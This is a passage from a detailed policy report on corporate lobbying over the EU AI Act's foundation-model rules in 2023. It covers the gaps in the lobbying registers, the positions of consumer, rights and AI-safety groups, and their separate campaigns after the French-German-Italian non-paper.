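A few days later, Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models. It compared the proposal to regulating the details of how a car is built instead of crash-testing it. Microsoft wanted duties only for the top tier, while Google wanted that tier removed. The watchdogs use the label "Big Tech" throughout, which hides this disagreement.

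### Contacts outside the registers

The registers covered only part of the lobbying. In Parliament, only the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had to declare their meetings, and some did so only after Schyns contacted them. The far-right Identity and Democracy group declared no meetings on AI. Assistants did not have to declare anything, although one told Schyns that successful lobbyists often prefer to meet assistants, who do much of the drafting.

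Until December 2024, only commissioners, their cabinets and the heads of departments at the Commission had to publish their meetings. The Commission then extended the duty to all managers, which added about 1,100 officials, according to Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?*. The 2023 count of 97 meetings therefore leaves out meetings with most of the officials who worked on the details. Industry's share of those meetings may have been higher or lower than its share of the published ones.

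The most serious gap in the evidence on the foundation-model dispute concerns the Council, whose diplomats did not have to declare meetings with lobbyists. The figures therefore cover Parliament and the Commission, which were both still proposing binding duties in November, but not the Council, where three governments were blocking them. The Swedish documents only partly fill this gap, because they show what companies sent to Stockholm but not what anyone said to ministers in Paris, Berlin or Rome.

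Even the record of a declared meeting usually lists only the date, participants and subject. In February 2024, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry after a complaint that the Commission did not always keep minutes of high-level meetings with lobbyists. Freedom-of-information law does not give access to MEPs' notes, so the watchdogs relied on what MEPs remembered. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, recalled that OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT and asked for "flexibility", and that members of Microsoft's ethics team had argued for voluntary commitments.

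Companies can also lobby through other organisations. In September 2022, BSA, a software industry association that Microsoft helped create, circulated a letter urging the EU to reject rules on general-purpose AI. Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of the small firms in its network to sign. The Alliance advised them not to. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, did sign. It replied that it forms its positions with its member associations and that the rules would affect many European start-ups too.

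### Did the lobbying change the law?

A company may get a meeting because an official already agrees with it or needs technical information. Its share of meetings also depends on how often it asks, and the registers do not include refused requests. Not every trade association opposes regulation; the DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted binding rules for the largest models. Spending is an even rougher measure because it covers lobbying on every digital law. The technology sector's EU lobbying budget rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023, and to €151 million in 2025 according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*.

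The events of 2023 are a better test. In February, Schyns thought the negotiations were highly unlikely to produce strict obligations for general-purpose AI. Four months later, after the busiest period of lobbying in the group's data for that year, Parliament adopted Article 28b. It required independent experts, copyright summaries and environmental measures over the companies' objections, though the lobbying may have helped persuade MEPs not to classify these models as high-risk, as "Byte by byte" argues.

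Corporate Europe Observatory gave two explanations for the autumn reversal. In its December statement, it called the position of France, Germany and Italy "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying". But while the talks were still going on, Vranken told Narayanan in an interview in *The Big Tech Lobby Watering Down the EU AI Act* that "what really changed matters" was the involvement of the European companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In March 2024, the group itself wrote that the two start-ups had made the difference.

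The second explanation fits the documents better. By October, Microsoft was asking for rules limited to the most capable models. The three governments rejected a separate tier for such models and wanted codes of conduct instead. Their position was closer to Microsoft's in 2022, when the company told the Council's Czech presidency that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. American companies had spent years promoting the idea that the law should regulate only uses of AI, which may have made it easier for European start-ups to win support for that idea.

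*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, reaches a similar conclusion. Wang reconstructed the decisions on general-purpose AI between June 2022 and December 2023 and compared them with several possible explanations. Wang argues that EU lawmakers largely resisted the multinationals until mid-2023 but gave way after European start-ups became involved. The start-ups had their own channels to national governments, offered information that officials found credible, and appealed to the EU's wish for technological independence. The thesis relies partly on company papers and lobbying records, so it is not entirely independent of the watchdogs' evidence.

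Other academic work supports the claim that businesses wanted weaker rules, but does not show how much influence they had. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analyses 505 responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation, held before it proposed the Act. Businesses were less worried about AI than NGOs, research institutes and other non-business groups were, and favoured laxer regulation. The difference was larger in countries with stronger AI industries. But businesses also supported some mandatory requirements, so the disagreement was over how strict the rules should be.

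Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 ways companies can bend regulation to their interests and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, some from the months of the trilogues. They say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their results also depended heavily on which articles they used. They identified lobbying in 40% of the articles drawn from researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of those they selected systematically from Reuters. They note that most existing work on corporate capture of AI rules comes from advocacy and civil society groups, and they cite Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation themselves.

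### The companies' replies

Google and Meta did not respond to Schyns, and Microsoft said it was "unable to accommodate" a request for comment. OpenAI answered questions about a separate set of documents, which Perrigo (2023) obtained for TIME and reported on in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The company had sought weaker rules in private while calling for stronger safeguards in public, and some of its proposed amendments later appeared in Parliament's text. According to the International Business Times, OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked it to comment on the draft, and that it based its comments on its experience of releasing GPT-3.

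That is a reasonable defence of talking to lawmakers, who need technical advice from the companies they regulate, but it does not explain why the private advice differed from the public message. Several companies and associations, including Apple, TikTok and DIGITALEUROPE, have rejected claims in later Corporate Europe Observatory reports, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. Google and Meta again did not respond.

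### What other campaigners could use

Consumer, rights and safety groups could not easily prove what companies were privately asking for in the foundation-model rules. Finding out took months of requests and appeals, and staff who knew which records to ask for. Corporate Europe Observatory published the papers from Sweden in full, so other groups could use them without repeating that work. Anyone who wanted outside experts to test models could now quote Microsoft's request to delete the mention of those experts from the law.

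Such documents also let campaigners answer the companies' arguments directly. After reading the OpenAI paper TIME obtained, Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now said the company was in effect telling officials to "trust us to self-regulate".

The meeting counts reached people who would never read a position paper. Vranken used them in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, an opinion piece for a general audience in Social Europe, and another campaign group, the Citizens, discussed them in its interview with him. Readers could see the imbalance between 84 meetings and 12 without understanding computing thresholds or model cards. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl later investigated the lobbying over the Code of Practice, again using interviews and the companies' own papers.

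## What did each kind of group want from the rules?

By October 2023, consumer groups, accountability groups and safety organisations had all published demands for the final text. They all wanted binding duties for foundation-model developers, with some form of outside check. They disagreed mainly about how widely the rules should apply. BEUC wanted strong rules for every generative AI system, whoever made it, whereas The Future Society wanted the strictest duties for about ten developers. The groups also disagreed about whether to focus on the harms chatbots were already causing or the harms more powerful models might cause.

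### Consumer groups

The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Ghost in the machine* (June 2023) is the fullest statement of the consumer case, with contributions from BEUC, the German consumer federation vzbv and Daniel Leufer of Access Now. The Council, a publicly funded body, concentrated on how generative AI affects the people who use it. A chatbot can give false information convincingly. It can also write in the first person and add emojis, which encourages users to treat it as human and makes them easier to manipulate. A shopping assistant that offers one answer instead of a page of results can steer people towards the platform's own products. The Council also covered harms to people who may never use these products, such as badly paid content moderators.

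The Council demanded that developers enter their models in a public register. Developers and the companies that offer their models to consumers would both have to publish their risk assessments, with a short version for consumers and a detailed one for experts. Independent researchers, authorities and other third parties could audit the models, the training data and the labelling of that data. Authorities could order a company to recall or delete a system that broke the law. For some uses, such as those that might exploit children, the Council thought a company might need approval before launching the system.

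The Council also examined how consumers could get compensation. The EU's product liability directive dated from 1985, and there was no agreement on whether it covered software. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, but consumers could use it only if they first proved that a company had broken a rule, such as one in the AI Act. To prove this, someone whom a bank's AI system had wrongly refused a loan would have needed technical and legal knowledge that few people have. The Council wanted companies to be liable without proof of fault and to carry the burden of proof. Its criticism helps explain why consumer groups cared about duties for developers. Without such duties in the AI Act, consumers would have had few rules they could accuse developers of breaking.

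BEUC published its position paper *AI and Generative AI* (2023) on 25 July. BEUC wanted specific rules for generative AI even outside high-risk uses, according to Mangin's *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*. Companies using such systems would have to monitor the effects on consumers for as long as the system was in use, and could put it on the market only if they could mitigate any risk they found.

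In its letter of 2 October, written for the trilogue that began that day, BEUC said that ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika would hardly be regulated if the rules covered only high-risk uses. BEUC also asked for a right to complain to a national authority, a right to an explanation of decisions by high-risk systems, and collective redress, which lets consumer associations go to court for many people at once. It had already asked for collective redress in *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), its response to the Commission's original proposal, where it also argued that outside assessment should be the norm for high-risk AI.

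BEUC's October letter made four points, and generative AI was the third. The first concerned a proposed "filter" that would have let developers decide whether their own systems were high-risk. The developer of a loan-scoring system, for example, could have avoided the strict rules by judging the system harmless. More than 100 civil society organisations had already signed an open letter against the idea. Consumer groups therefore had to divide their effort between foundation models and the older fight over high-risk uses.

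Consumer groups were also trying to use existing law. In June, groups from 14 countries had asked their national authorities to investigate generative AI, as BEUC announced in *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023). National associations supported Parliament's approach too. In *Recommendations to Improve the AI Act* (2023), vzbv backed Parliament's proposed duties for providers of foundation models used in generative AI.

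### Rights and accountability groups

AlgorithmWatch worried most that nobody would be responsible when something went wrong. In July 2023 it held a workshop with the University of Amsterdam for about 20 academics and NGO staff, and published the results in September as *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023). The organisers did not ask every participant to endorse every recommendation.

In the bank example, both companies would have had to assess their effects on people's rights. The model's developer would have examined the foreseeable results of its training and design choices, and the bank would have examined how its loan system treated applicants. Both would have published their findings, and independent auditors would have checked them. A rejected applicant could have enforced their rights against either company without working out which had caused the problem. If the alleged harm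 was plausible, the company would have had to show that it had done all it reasonably could to prevent it. AlgorithmWatch also suggested other forms of compensation for cases in which no company was directly responsible.

AlgorithmWatch also wanted authorities to check whether developers' contracts were fair, because large developers could dictate terms to their customers. It wanted the Commission to set out in secondary legislation how companies should assess their impact on rights, with NGOs and affected communities taking part. It did not want technical standards bodies to decide this, because industry was strongly represented in them and civil society was not. EDRi thought Parliament's text was too narrow.

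Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more satisfied with Parliament's work. It had earlier joined more than 60 AI experts and 12 institutions in signing a brief that set out five considerations for regulating these models and warned of their inherent risks to people's rights and safety. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), a letter of 10 August to Parliament's negotiators, named three points they should not give up. Developers should have their own duties, a legal disclaimer should not let them avoid those duties, and the definition should cover more than the language and image models then in the news.

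Mozilla also found weaknesses in Article 28b. Parliament had required independent experts without defining independence or the experts' role, and Mozilla feared this would produce a "performative check-box exercise". Parliament also relied on benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, although developers often wrote these themselves and they quickly went out of date. Mozilla wanted the AI Office to consult specialists with no current industry ties when drawing up guidance on testing.

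On open source, Mozilla departed from BEUC's principle of equal rules for everyone. It wanted lighter duties for small and community-run projects, but said it was not seeking an exemption for its own commercial work.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches the social effects of AI, made demands that a safety organisation could equally have made. In *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (October 2023), it asked negotiators to keep Article 28b in full and add to it. It wanted the Act to require developers to notify authorities when they began a large training run, and to disclose the computing power and the results of capability tests. It also wanted outsiders to assess foundation models before they reached the market.

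### Safety organisations

The Future of Life Institute wanted Parliament's duties to apply to all general-purpose AI systems, including those on which no other company builds, and did not ask for tiers. Brakel and Uuk (2023) set out this position in July in *FLI Position Paper*. They feared that a narrower rule would reward developers for restricting access to their models. A developer could bar European firms from building on its model, argue that the model was therefore not a foundation model and avoid the extra duties. They gave Anthropic's Claude as an example of a system that might fall outside the category, because they believed at the time that the company offered it only as a finished product.

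They also proposed "know-your-customer" checks, modelled on those in finance. The developer would ask business customers how they intended to use its model, check regularly that they were doing so, and restrict access if it found a risk. If the bank had signed up to build a chatbot about card fees and then used the model to score loan applicants, the developer would have had to notice and act. The checks would have filled a gap, since one model could have thousands of uses. But they would also have given developers more power over their customers, whom AlgorithmWatch already thought too weak. Brakel and Uuk anticipated part of this problem and wanted to limit the checks to necessary information and protect trade secrets.

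Their demand for testing was among the strictest from any group. They wanted an accredited outside body to examine the developer's quality management and documentation, and auditors to test the model for dangerous capabilities, possible use in weapons and risks to society. The developer could not release the model without a certificate. Their concerns went beyond catastrophe, and their list of harms began with discrimination and included invented answers and political disinformation as well as chemical, biological and cyber weapons.

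The Future Society wanted duties to increase with a model's abilities. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), published on 27 September, described three levels:

- "Type-II" models were the most advanced. About ten providers made them and would have to meet every requirement.
- "Type-I" models were less capable general-purpose models. About 14 providers made them, six of which also made Type-II models, and they would meet some of the requirements.
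- Generative AI systems built on these models came from more than 400 providers, which would have the fewest duties.

These figures imply that about 18 companies made general-purpose models at either level, and that most companies selling generative AI would have had only the lightest duties. The Future Society wanted to sort models by how general their capabilities were, using the computing power used in training as an approximation until better measures existed.

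Two more safety organisations focused on the most capable models. RCG, an international organisation that advises policymakers on advanced AI, wanted a legal category of "frontier models". Authorities would set a threshold for the training process, and outside evaluators would test the models above it. In a November interview with Table.Media, Daniel Privitera, the head of KIRA, argued for limiting strict rules to the strongest models. Privitera also thought that letting American developers write their own rules would harm Europe.

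| | Consumer groups | Accountability groups | Safety organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should be covered? | All generative AI, from companies of any size | Developers and the companies using their models; Mozilla wanted lighter duties for open source | Brakel and Uuk wanted duties for all general-purpose systems; The Future Society wanted full duties for about ten providers |
| Which harms count? | Manipulation, false information, fraud, loss of privacy, bias | Discrimination, poor working conditions, environmental damage, copyright breaches, risks to society | Discrimination and disinformation, but also weapons and dangerous capabilities |
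| Who checks? | Authorities, independent researchers and other third parties | Independent auditors and experts without industry ties | Outside evaluators, with a certificate before release in Brakel and Uuk's plan |
| Who is liable? | Companies, without proof of fault; consumer associations could sue for groups | Any company in the chain, with the burden of proof on the company if harm is plausible | Developers could not disclaim their duties, but Brakel and Uuk proposed no new right to compensation |

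The groups differ most in the last row. Consumer and accountability groups wanted people to be able to act after a harm, while the Future of Life Institute put most of its effort into stopping dangerous models before release. The Institute's priority is understandable because compensation is a poor remedy for an attack with a biological weapon, but certifying a model before release does little for someone a chatbot has already misled.

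### The disagreement over tiers

BEUC objected more strongly to tiers once it saw the compromise that negotiators were due to discuss on 24 October. In *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (2023), a statement issued on 23 October, it warned that only systems from very large companies might face adequate rules, while many others could be left with "only weak transparency requirements". It also thought the method for sorting models was so complicated that regulators, consumers and companies would not know which rules applied.

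BEUC's underlying argument was that a company's size is a poor guide to the danger of its product. A companion chatbot that manipulates a lonely user does the same harm whether Google or a ten-person firm made it. BEUC added in its letter of 2 October that few people had heard of OpenAI until recently, so a small company that escaped the rules might soon be a large one.

The Future Society focused on the model rather than the consumer. It argued that a model that can do more tasks can also fail or be misused in more ways, so its developer should do more to control it. It considered computing power a practical measure because developers know in advance how much they will use, since it accounts for much of their costs. Bruegel added an economic reason for using such measures, that the developers of the largest models can probably best afford to comply.

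Each argument is sound for the harms it addresses. Helping someone design a weapon requires advanced capabilities, so a capability threshold makes sense for that risk. Manipulating a companion chatbot's users or inventing facts about a real person requires much less capability. A law that ranked every kind of harm by computing power would therefore have ranked many consumer risks too low.

AlgorithmWatch made a similar criticism in November, after the talks had broken down. In *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023), it objected that the proposed criteria for "high-impact" models covered the models' characteristics but not their effects on society. It argued that a large model could be safer than a small one if its developer had trained it carefully, and that someone with bad intentions could do great harm with an average model. AlgorithmWatch still accepted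 that there were good reasons to vary duties according to impact, but it wanted social scientists, NGOs and affected communities to help define impact.

The two sides could, in principle, have compromised. The Future Society kept some duties for every tier, and BEUC objected to weak rules at the bottom rather than extra duties at the top. Negotiators could have kept Parliament's Article 28b for all models and added stricter testing for the most capable. But tiers also made it easier to cut duties at the bottom while pointing to tough rules at the top. Spain's draft of 5 November did much of what BEUC had feared by exempting ordinary models from Article 28b's duty to identify and reduce risks.

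One weakness in the case for equal duties was Brakel and Uuk's assumption that nearly all developers of general-purpose AI were large American or Chinese companies that could absorb the costs. By November, France was defending Mistral, which Corporate Europe Observatory described as a company of 18 people. Certification for every model would have been far harder for Mistral than for Google. Exempting smaller models might have answered that complaint, but it would not necessarily have saved the stricter rules, since France, Germany and Italy later rejected tiered rules as well.

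Companies were also arguing about tiers, which made the safety organisations' position easy to misread. Microsoft wanted the law to address only the most capable models, which sounds close to KIRA's request. The Future Society's plan was stricter, because it would also have placed duties on less capable models. Start-up associations opposed the compromise for the opposite reason to BEUC. On the day of BEUC's October statement, about 15 of them complained in an open letter that the rules were unclear and the obligations too heavy, according to Mangin, in *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations*.

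### What they could all accept

All three kinds of group wanted the law to impose duties on developers. Their reasons differed, but neither a consumer association nor a safety researcher could make a developer fix its model unless the law required it.

They also agreed that developers should not be the only ones to check their own models. Brakel and Uuk wanted an accredited body with the power to stop a release, AlgorithmWatch wanted audits of impact assessments throughout a system's life, and the Norwegian Consumer Council wanted models open to independent researchers as well as authorities. These proposals are compatible, though the details would have needed work. A certifier could test a model before release, and researchers could later look for problems the certifier had missed.

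The groups agreed most closely about an exemption that the Council of the EU had kept in its final position. It covered providers that excluded high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had reason to expect misuse. AlgorithmWatch, Mozilla and the Future of Life Institute all asked negotiators to reject it. The Norwegian Consumer Council also doubted it, warning that a weak test of good faith could lead to "meaningless disclaimers".

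These shared demands made voluntary rules unattractive to all the groups well before France, Germany and Italy proposed a code of conduct. The Norwegian Consumer Council thought industry guidelines tended towards the weakest standards companies could agree on and lacked independent oversight. AlgorithmWatch rejected self-regulation as a substitute for law, and Brakel and Uuk did not trust companies to police themselves.

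### Existential risk and present harm

The groups agreed on these demands but still distrusted each other. Much of the distrust concerned existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. In June, the Norwegian Consumer Council criticised calls to pause AI development because of this risk, citing the Future of Life Institute's open letter as an example. It accepted that such calls also covered problems of accountability and safety, but feared that focusing on hypothetical future systems would leave existing harms "insufficiently regulated".

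The Council went too far when it argued that calling AI an existential threat implies that discrimination and privacy are marginal concerns. A person can worry about both, and a month later Brakel and Uuk asked for rules on both. The Council also dismissed artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human abilities across most intellectual tasks, partly because it believed generative models could not think or reason. That was a contestable basis for policy in 2023, and later models have made it much weaker. The Council's political concern was more persuasive, because lawmakers had only a few months left to negotiate and time spent on one risk could leave less for another.

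Corporate Europe Observatory directed its criticism at the companies. In "Byte by byte", it argued that talk of existential risk gave them access to senior politicians and let them look responsible by making voluntary promises about the distant future. It also said this talk distracted from harms such as the biased algorithms that had led to thousands of people being falsely accused of benefit fraud in the Netherlands, Britain and Australia. The group gave no example of a company getting a meeting by talking about existential risk, so its claim about access is weaker than its evidence on lobbying papers.

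Yet in the same investigation, Corporate Europe Observatory used The Future Society's work as evidence against the companies. It quoted the organisation's complaint of "corporate irresponsibility", that developers warned regulators of great dangers while racing to build more capable models. It also regretted that an EU expert group had not taken the philosopher Thomas Metzinger seriously when he proposed red lines for AI that people can no longer understand or control. It was thus willing to discuss severe future risks when the discussion led to limits on companies, but distrusted companies' use of those risks to argue for voluntary commitments.

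In November, AlgorithmWatch objected to the wording of Spain's proposal, which it said would postpone the duty to monitor systemic risks until models became more powerful. Until then, it argued, companies would not have to monitor existing problems, including the unchecked use of personal data, the exploitation of data workers and the reinforcement of inequality. The dispute over existential risk mattered in practice because the law's definition of a dangerous model would determine which harms developers had to look for.

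## How far did the groups act together in late 2023?

The groups mostly campaigned separately. Between 9 November, when France, Germany and Italy halted the talks, and the deal of 9 December, safety organisations, academics, authors, rights groups and a lobbying watchdog all called for binding rules on foundation models, usually in their own names. No joint letter from consumer groups, lobbying watchdogs and safety organisations is known. The groups shared arguments, especially the claim that corporate lobbying had caused the governments' reversal. The largest joint letter of the period, which 70 civil society groups signed on 8 December, was about police use of AI and did not mention foundation models.

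### The first responses

On 21 November, three days after the non-paper, the Future of Life Institute published *Miles Apart* (2023), a table comparing European and American proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. The institute concluded that the non-paper contained the fewest provisions on foundation models and fell below even the minimum in the White House's recent executive order. This was a useful reply to the fear that Europe would place burdens on its developers that American developers did not face.

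The Institute then answered the three governments in more detail on a web page, *Protect the EU AI Act*. It argued that companies such as OpenAI already sell access to their models, so the law could reasonably treat a model as a product. It also noted that Google researchers had introduced model cards in 2019 and that many developers already used them. Making them compulsory would therefore change little, especially as nobody outside the company checks what developers write in them.

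Its best example of a failed voluntary code was the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, which the Commission could not stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving. The comparison is imperfect, because the non-paper would have made model cards mandatory and allowed for sanctions later. But at first, a developer that published a poor card would have faced no greater penalty than X did.

At the end of the month, the Institute used the slogan "Save the EU AI Act" as the title of a newsletter to more than 41,000 subscribers. It urged lawmakers to include foundation models in the Act. It also promoted an article by the Institute's Risto Uuk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Institute, arguing that an exemption would hurt start-ups. The campaign carried only the Institute's name.

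Netzwerk Autorenrechte, a network of 15 organisations representing authors and translators in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, had a different complaint. After news of the non-paper broke, it wrote to Robert Habeck, Volker Wissing, Emmanuel Macron and Giorgia Meloni, objecting that the governments were abandoning an earlier consensus on transparency and liability for developers of generative AI. The creative sector mainly wanted developers to reveal where their training data came from, according to Fortune (2023).

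The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published its own appeal, *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*. The centre wanted to keep Article 28b, and cited the recent dismissal and rehiring of key figures at OpenAI as evidence that developers' internal governance was fragile. It described Article 28b as a tiered system, although Parliament's text covered every foundation model and the tiers came from the October compromise.

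### Letters and statements from 26 to 30 November

On 26 November, the AI4People Institute, a Brussels organisation that works on AI ethics, sent Macron, Meloni and Olaf Scholz an open letter, *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023). The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the institute's president, Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, signed it, and 16 others co-signed. Most of the co-signatories were academics, but one, Patrice Chazerand, was a former public affairs director at DIGITALEUROPE, which three days earlier had published its letter supporting the three governments.

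Floridi and the others argued that codes of conduct reward companies that risk doing little and disadvantage those that comply. They also thought that a patchwork of rules written by individual companies or sectors would be expensive for the companies themselves. They asked the leaders to approve the Act "in its original form", which was confusing because the Commission's original proposal contained nothing on general-purpose AI. The institute's accompanying statement, *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), was clearer, defending Parliament's proposal and particularly its rules for foundation models.

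Two days later, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government, warning that if foundation models were dropped from the Act, people would regard a weakened or failed law as a "historic failure". Verfassungsblog, which quoted the letter, did not name the signatories.

On 29 November, researchers, think tanks and civil society organisations, including the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute (2023), published a letter supporting Spain's approach to foundation models. The signatories saw it as a balanced refinement of Parliament's position, and noted that the G7 code and the new British and American safety institutes were not regulation. They also wanted lawmakers to resist lobbying by large technology companies, according to a short summary, *Prominent Scholars and Organizations Back Spanish Approach for Managing AI Risks* (2023).

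Separately, the human-rights organisation Amnesty International (2023) criticised the three governments. Its secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged them not to undermine the Act by giving in to the industry's claim that regulation would curb innovation. She called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023), an Italian news agency report of 29 November.

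Germany's federal and state data protection authorities opposed their own government's position too. In a joint statement that Table.Media reported on 30 November, they rejected self-regulation for foundation models, saying the legal uncertainty would unsettle citizens and companies. Unlike the campaign groups, they were public regulators with experience of enforcing a technology law.

### The YouGov poll

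Control AI, a British group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, used a YouGov poll to argue that the public wanted binding rules. YouGov surveyed 4,393 adults online between 21 and 28 November: 1,095 in France, 1,136 in Germany, 1,110 in Spain and 1,052 in Italy. It weighted each sample to represent the country's adult population.

Control AI reported the results in *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023). In all four countries:

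- more than 80% thought the Act should hold the creators of AI models wholly or partly responsible for harm the models cause, and no more than 6% would hold only the distributors responsible;
- more than two-thirds thought the Act should require creators of foundation models to prove that their models are safe, including 78% in Spain;
- at least 63% wanted governments to make companies register training runs for powerful models;
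- more than 60% did not trust technology chief executives to act in the public interest on AI.

These majorities are large, including in the three countries whose governments opposed binding rules. But Control AI's announcement paraphrased the questions instead of quoting them, so it is unclear whether YouGov explained what a foundation model was or mentioned the possible cost to European companies. Few people would have had a settled opinion on the subject, so the wording could have affected the results considerably.

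Others then overstated the results. The Future of Life Institute told its subscribers that over 80% of the Europeans polled disagreed with the three governments. That figure came from the question about responsibility for harm. Someone could want developers to pay for damage and still prefer a code of conduct for testing and documentation. The question about proving safety was much closer to the dispute, and it drew a smaller majority. Davies wrote in the Euronews article *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* that over 80% wanted developers to be legally liable instead of shifting the blame to smaller businesses, but didn't mention that the 80% included people who held the developers only partly responsible.

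### The last appeals before the deal

On 1 December, Stanford CRFM proposed a compromise. All foundation-model developers would register their models and publish a transparency report with details including data sources, computing power, known risks and test results. Models with a large impact on society would also face independent audits. The AI Office would decide which models these were, using measures such as the number of people or businesses that relied on them.

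The researchers also estimated what each disclosure would cost beyond developers' normal work. They rated most of the costs as minimal because developers already had the information. They asked companies that complained about the burden to say which items were so expensive. The estimates were informal and left out lawyers' fees, but they were more relevant to the dispute than the €300,000 compliance figure in DIGITALEUROPE's letter, which concerned companies making AI products.

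Corporate Europe Observatory issued its appeal on 6 December, as the final trilogue began, and was the only signatory. It asked lawmakers to put the public interest ahead of "corporate greed", but took no position on tiers, audits or thresholds. Its researcher Bram Vranken wanted to end Big Tech lobbying where the public interest was at risk, and compared the companies to the tobacco industry, which public health officials had eventually shut out.

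BEUC seems to have published nothing about the non-paper in November. It had set out its position in October, before the three governments intervened. In *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023), it criticised the final deal, partly because the law did not require independent audits of the models behind systems like ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute had also asked for external testing, but there is no sign that the two organisations campaigned for it together.

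### Who signed with whom

Accounts from the time show that the groups held similar positions, which could easily be mistaken for a joint defence. Stanford CRFM listed groups "across the ideological spectrum" that wanted requirements for foundation models, among them the Future of Life Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Open Future, the AI Now Institute and Europe's creative sector. Each of them did want requirements, but the list doesn't show that they formed a coalition. Davies covered AI4People's letter and Control AI's poll, which the two organisations had published separately, in one article under the headline that experts and the public agreed.

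The signatures give a better test.

| Letter | Who signed | Consumer groups, lobbying watchdogs or safety organisations among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Netzwerk Autorenrechte, after 19 November | A network of 15 authors' and translators' organisations | None |
| AI4People, 26 November | 18 people, mostly academics | None |
| Letter to the German government, 28 November | AI experts | Unknown |
| Letter supporting Spain, 29 November | Researchers, think tanks and civil society groups, including the Open Markets Institute | Unknown |
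| Letter on police AI, 8 December | 70 civil society groups and 34 individuals | Not BEUC, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl, the Future of Life Institute or Control AI |

The letter supporting Spain is the most likely exception. An anti-monopoly group signed it alongside researchers and other organisations, which may well have included safety organisations. BEUC is much less likely to have signed, because it had criticised tiered rules a month earlier and Spain's approach was tiered. BEUC and The Future Society could both have signed a letter only if it avoided the question of tiering.

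The campaigners supported different texts. AI4People backed Parliament's version, the signatories of 29 November backed Spain's, and Stanford CRFM wrote its own. Supporting different texts was probably sensible while the aim was to stop an exemption, since any of them would have been stricter than the non-paper, but it gave negotiators less guidance on what to keep once they started to compromise.

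About thirty organisations signed a joint industry letter of 23 November, five days after the non-paper, as Agence Europe's *Thirty organisations insist on need to base approach to legislation* (2023) reported. They had an advantage because national industry groups already worked together through the association DIGITALEUROPE. Consumer groups had BEUC and digital-rights groups had EDRi, but no similar body connected either of them with the safety organisations. Less than three weeks separated the non-paper from the final trilogue, which left little time to build such a body or overcome the groups' distrust of each other.

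### Shared arguments

The lobbying watchdogs' account spread well beyond their own members. In Social Europe, Vranken wrote that American companies had lobbied for years and then received "unexpected support" from Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The Future of Life Institute gave its subscribers much the same explanation, blaming "two years of intense lobbying by major American tech companies", joined by French and German AI companies that also wanted to avoid regulation.

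The Institute did not cite Corporate Europe Observatory, and it could have reached this view by itself. TIME had published OpenAI's lobbying paper months earlier, and the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, was already arguing with Cédric O in public. However, the Institute had earlier written, on the web page linked from the newsletter, that the governments were "presumably" protecting Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but by the end of November it put American lobbying first, as the watchdogs did.

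Other campaigners also blamed lobbying. Control AI wrote of "increasingly aggressive efforts by France, Germany and Big Tech" to exempt foundation models. AI4People went furthest, claiming that the three governments' position represented "non-European interests" and calling the lobbying a "brazen attack on our democracy". The only support it offered was a reference to recent criticism by the EU commissioner Thierry Breton. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Jascha Bareis did credit Corporate Europe Observatory and used its figures on lobbying budgets and meetings.

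Campaigners repeated the weaker of the watchdogs' two explanations, which blamed American companies more than Mistral and Aleph Alpha. But blaming foreign companies was useful because it let campaigners use the governments' argument about European independence against them. Control AI did this by calling Mistral "American-funded".

The safety organisations agreed with the watchdogs about the problem but did not call for the same solution. Vranken wanted to keep large technology companies away from lawmakers, whereas the Future of Life Institute asked only for rules on foundation models. The Institute was also trying to influence the law, so restrictions on lobbying might have affected it too, depending on how lawmakers wrote them.

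The Future of Life Institute, AI4People and the Centre for Future Generations also all cited the European DIGITAL SME Alliance and its 45,000 businesses. The Alliance was useful to them because it contradicted the claim that rules for model developers would hurt small companies. But its president wanted rules only for models that dominated the market, while AI4People was defending the duties Parliament had proposed for all foundation models. None of the three groups mentioned this difference.

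The Institute also used consumer arguments, warning that codes of conduct would not protect consumers enough and that users would be unable to avoid the largest developers' products. Its web page was mostly about bias, unreliable answers and the burden on smaller companies, with only one sentence on weapons and pathogens. Yet the list in its newsletter of those who opposed the three governments included Parliament, other member states, European businesses, AI experts and the public, but no consumer, rights or watchdog group.

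### The letter of 8 December

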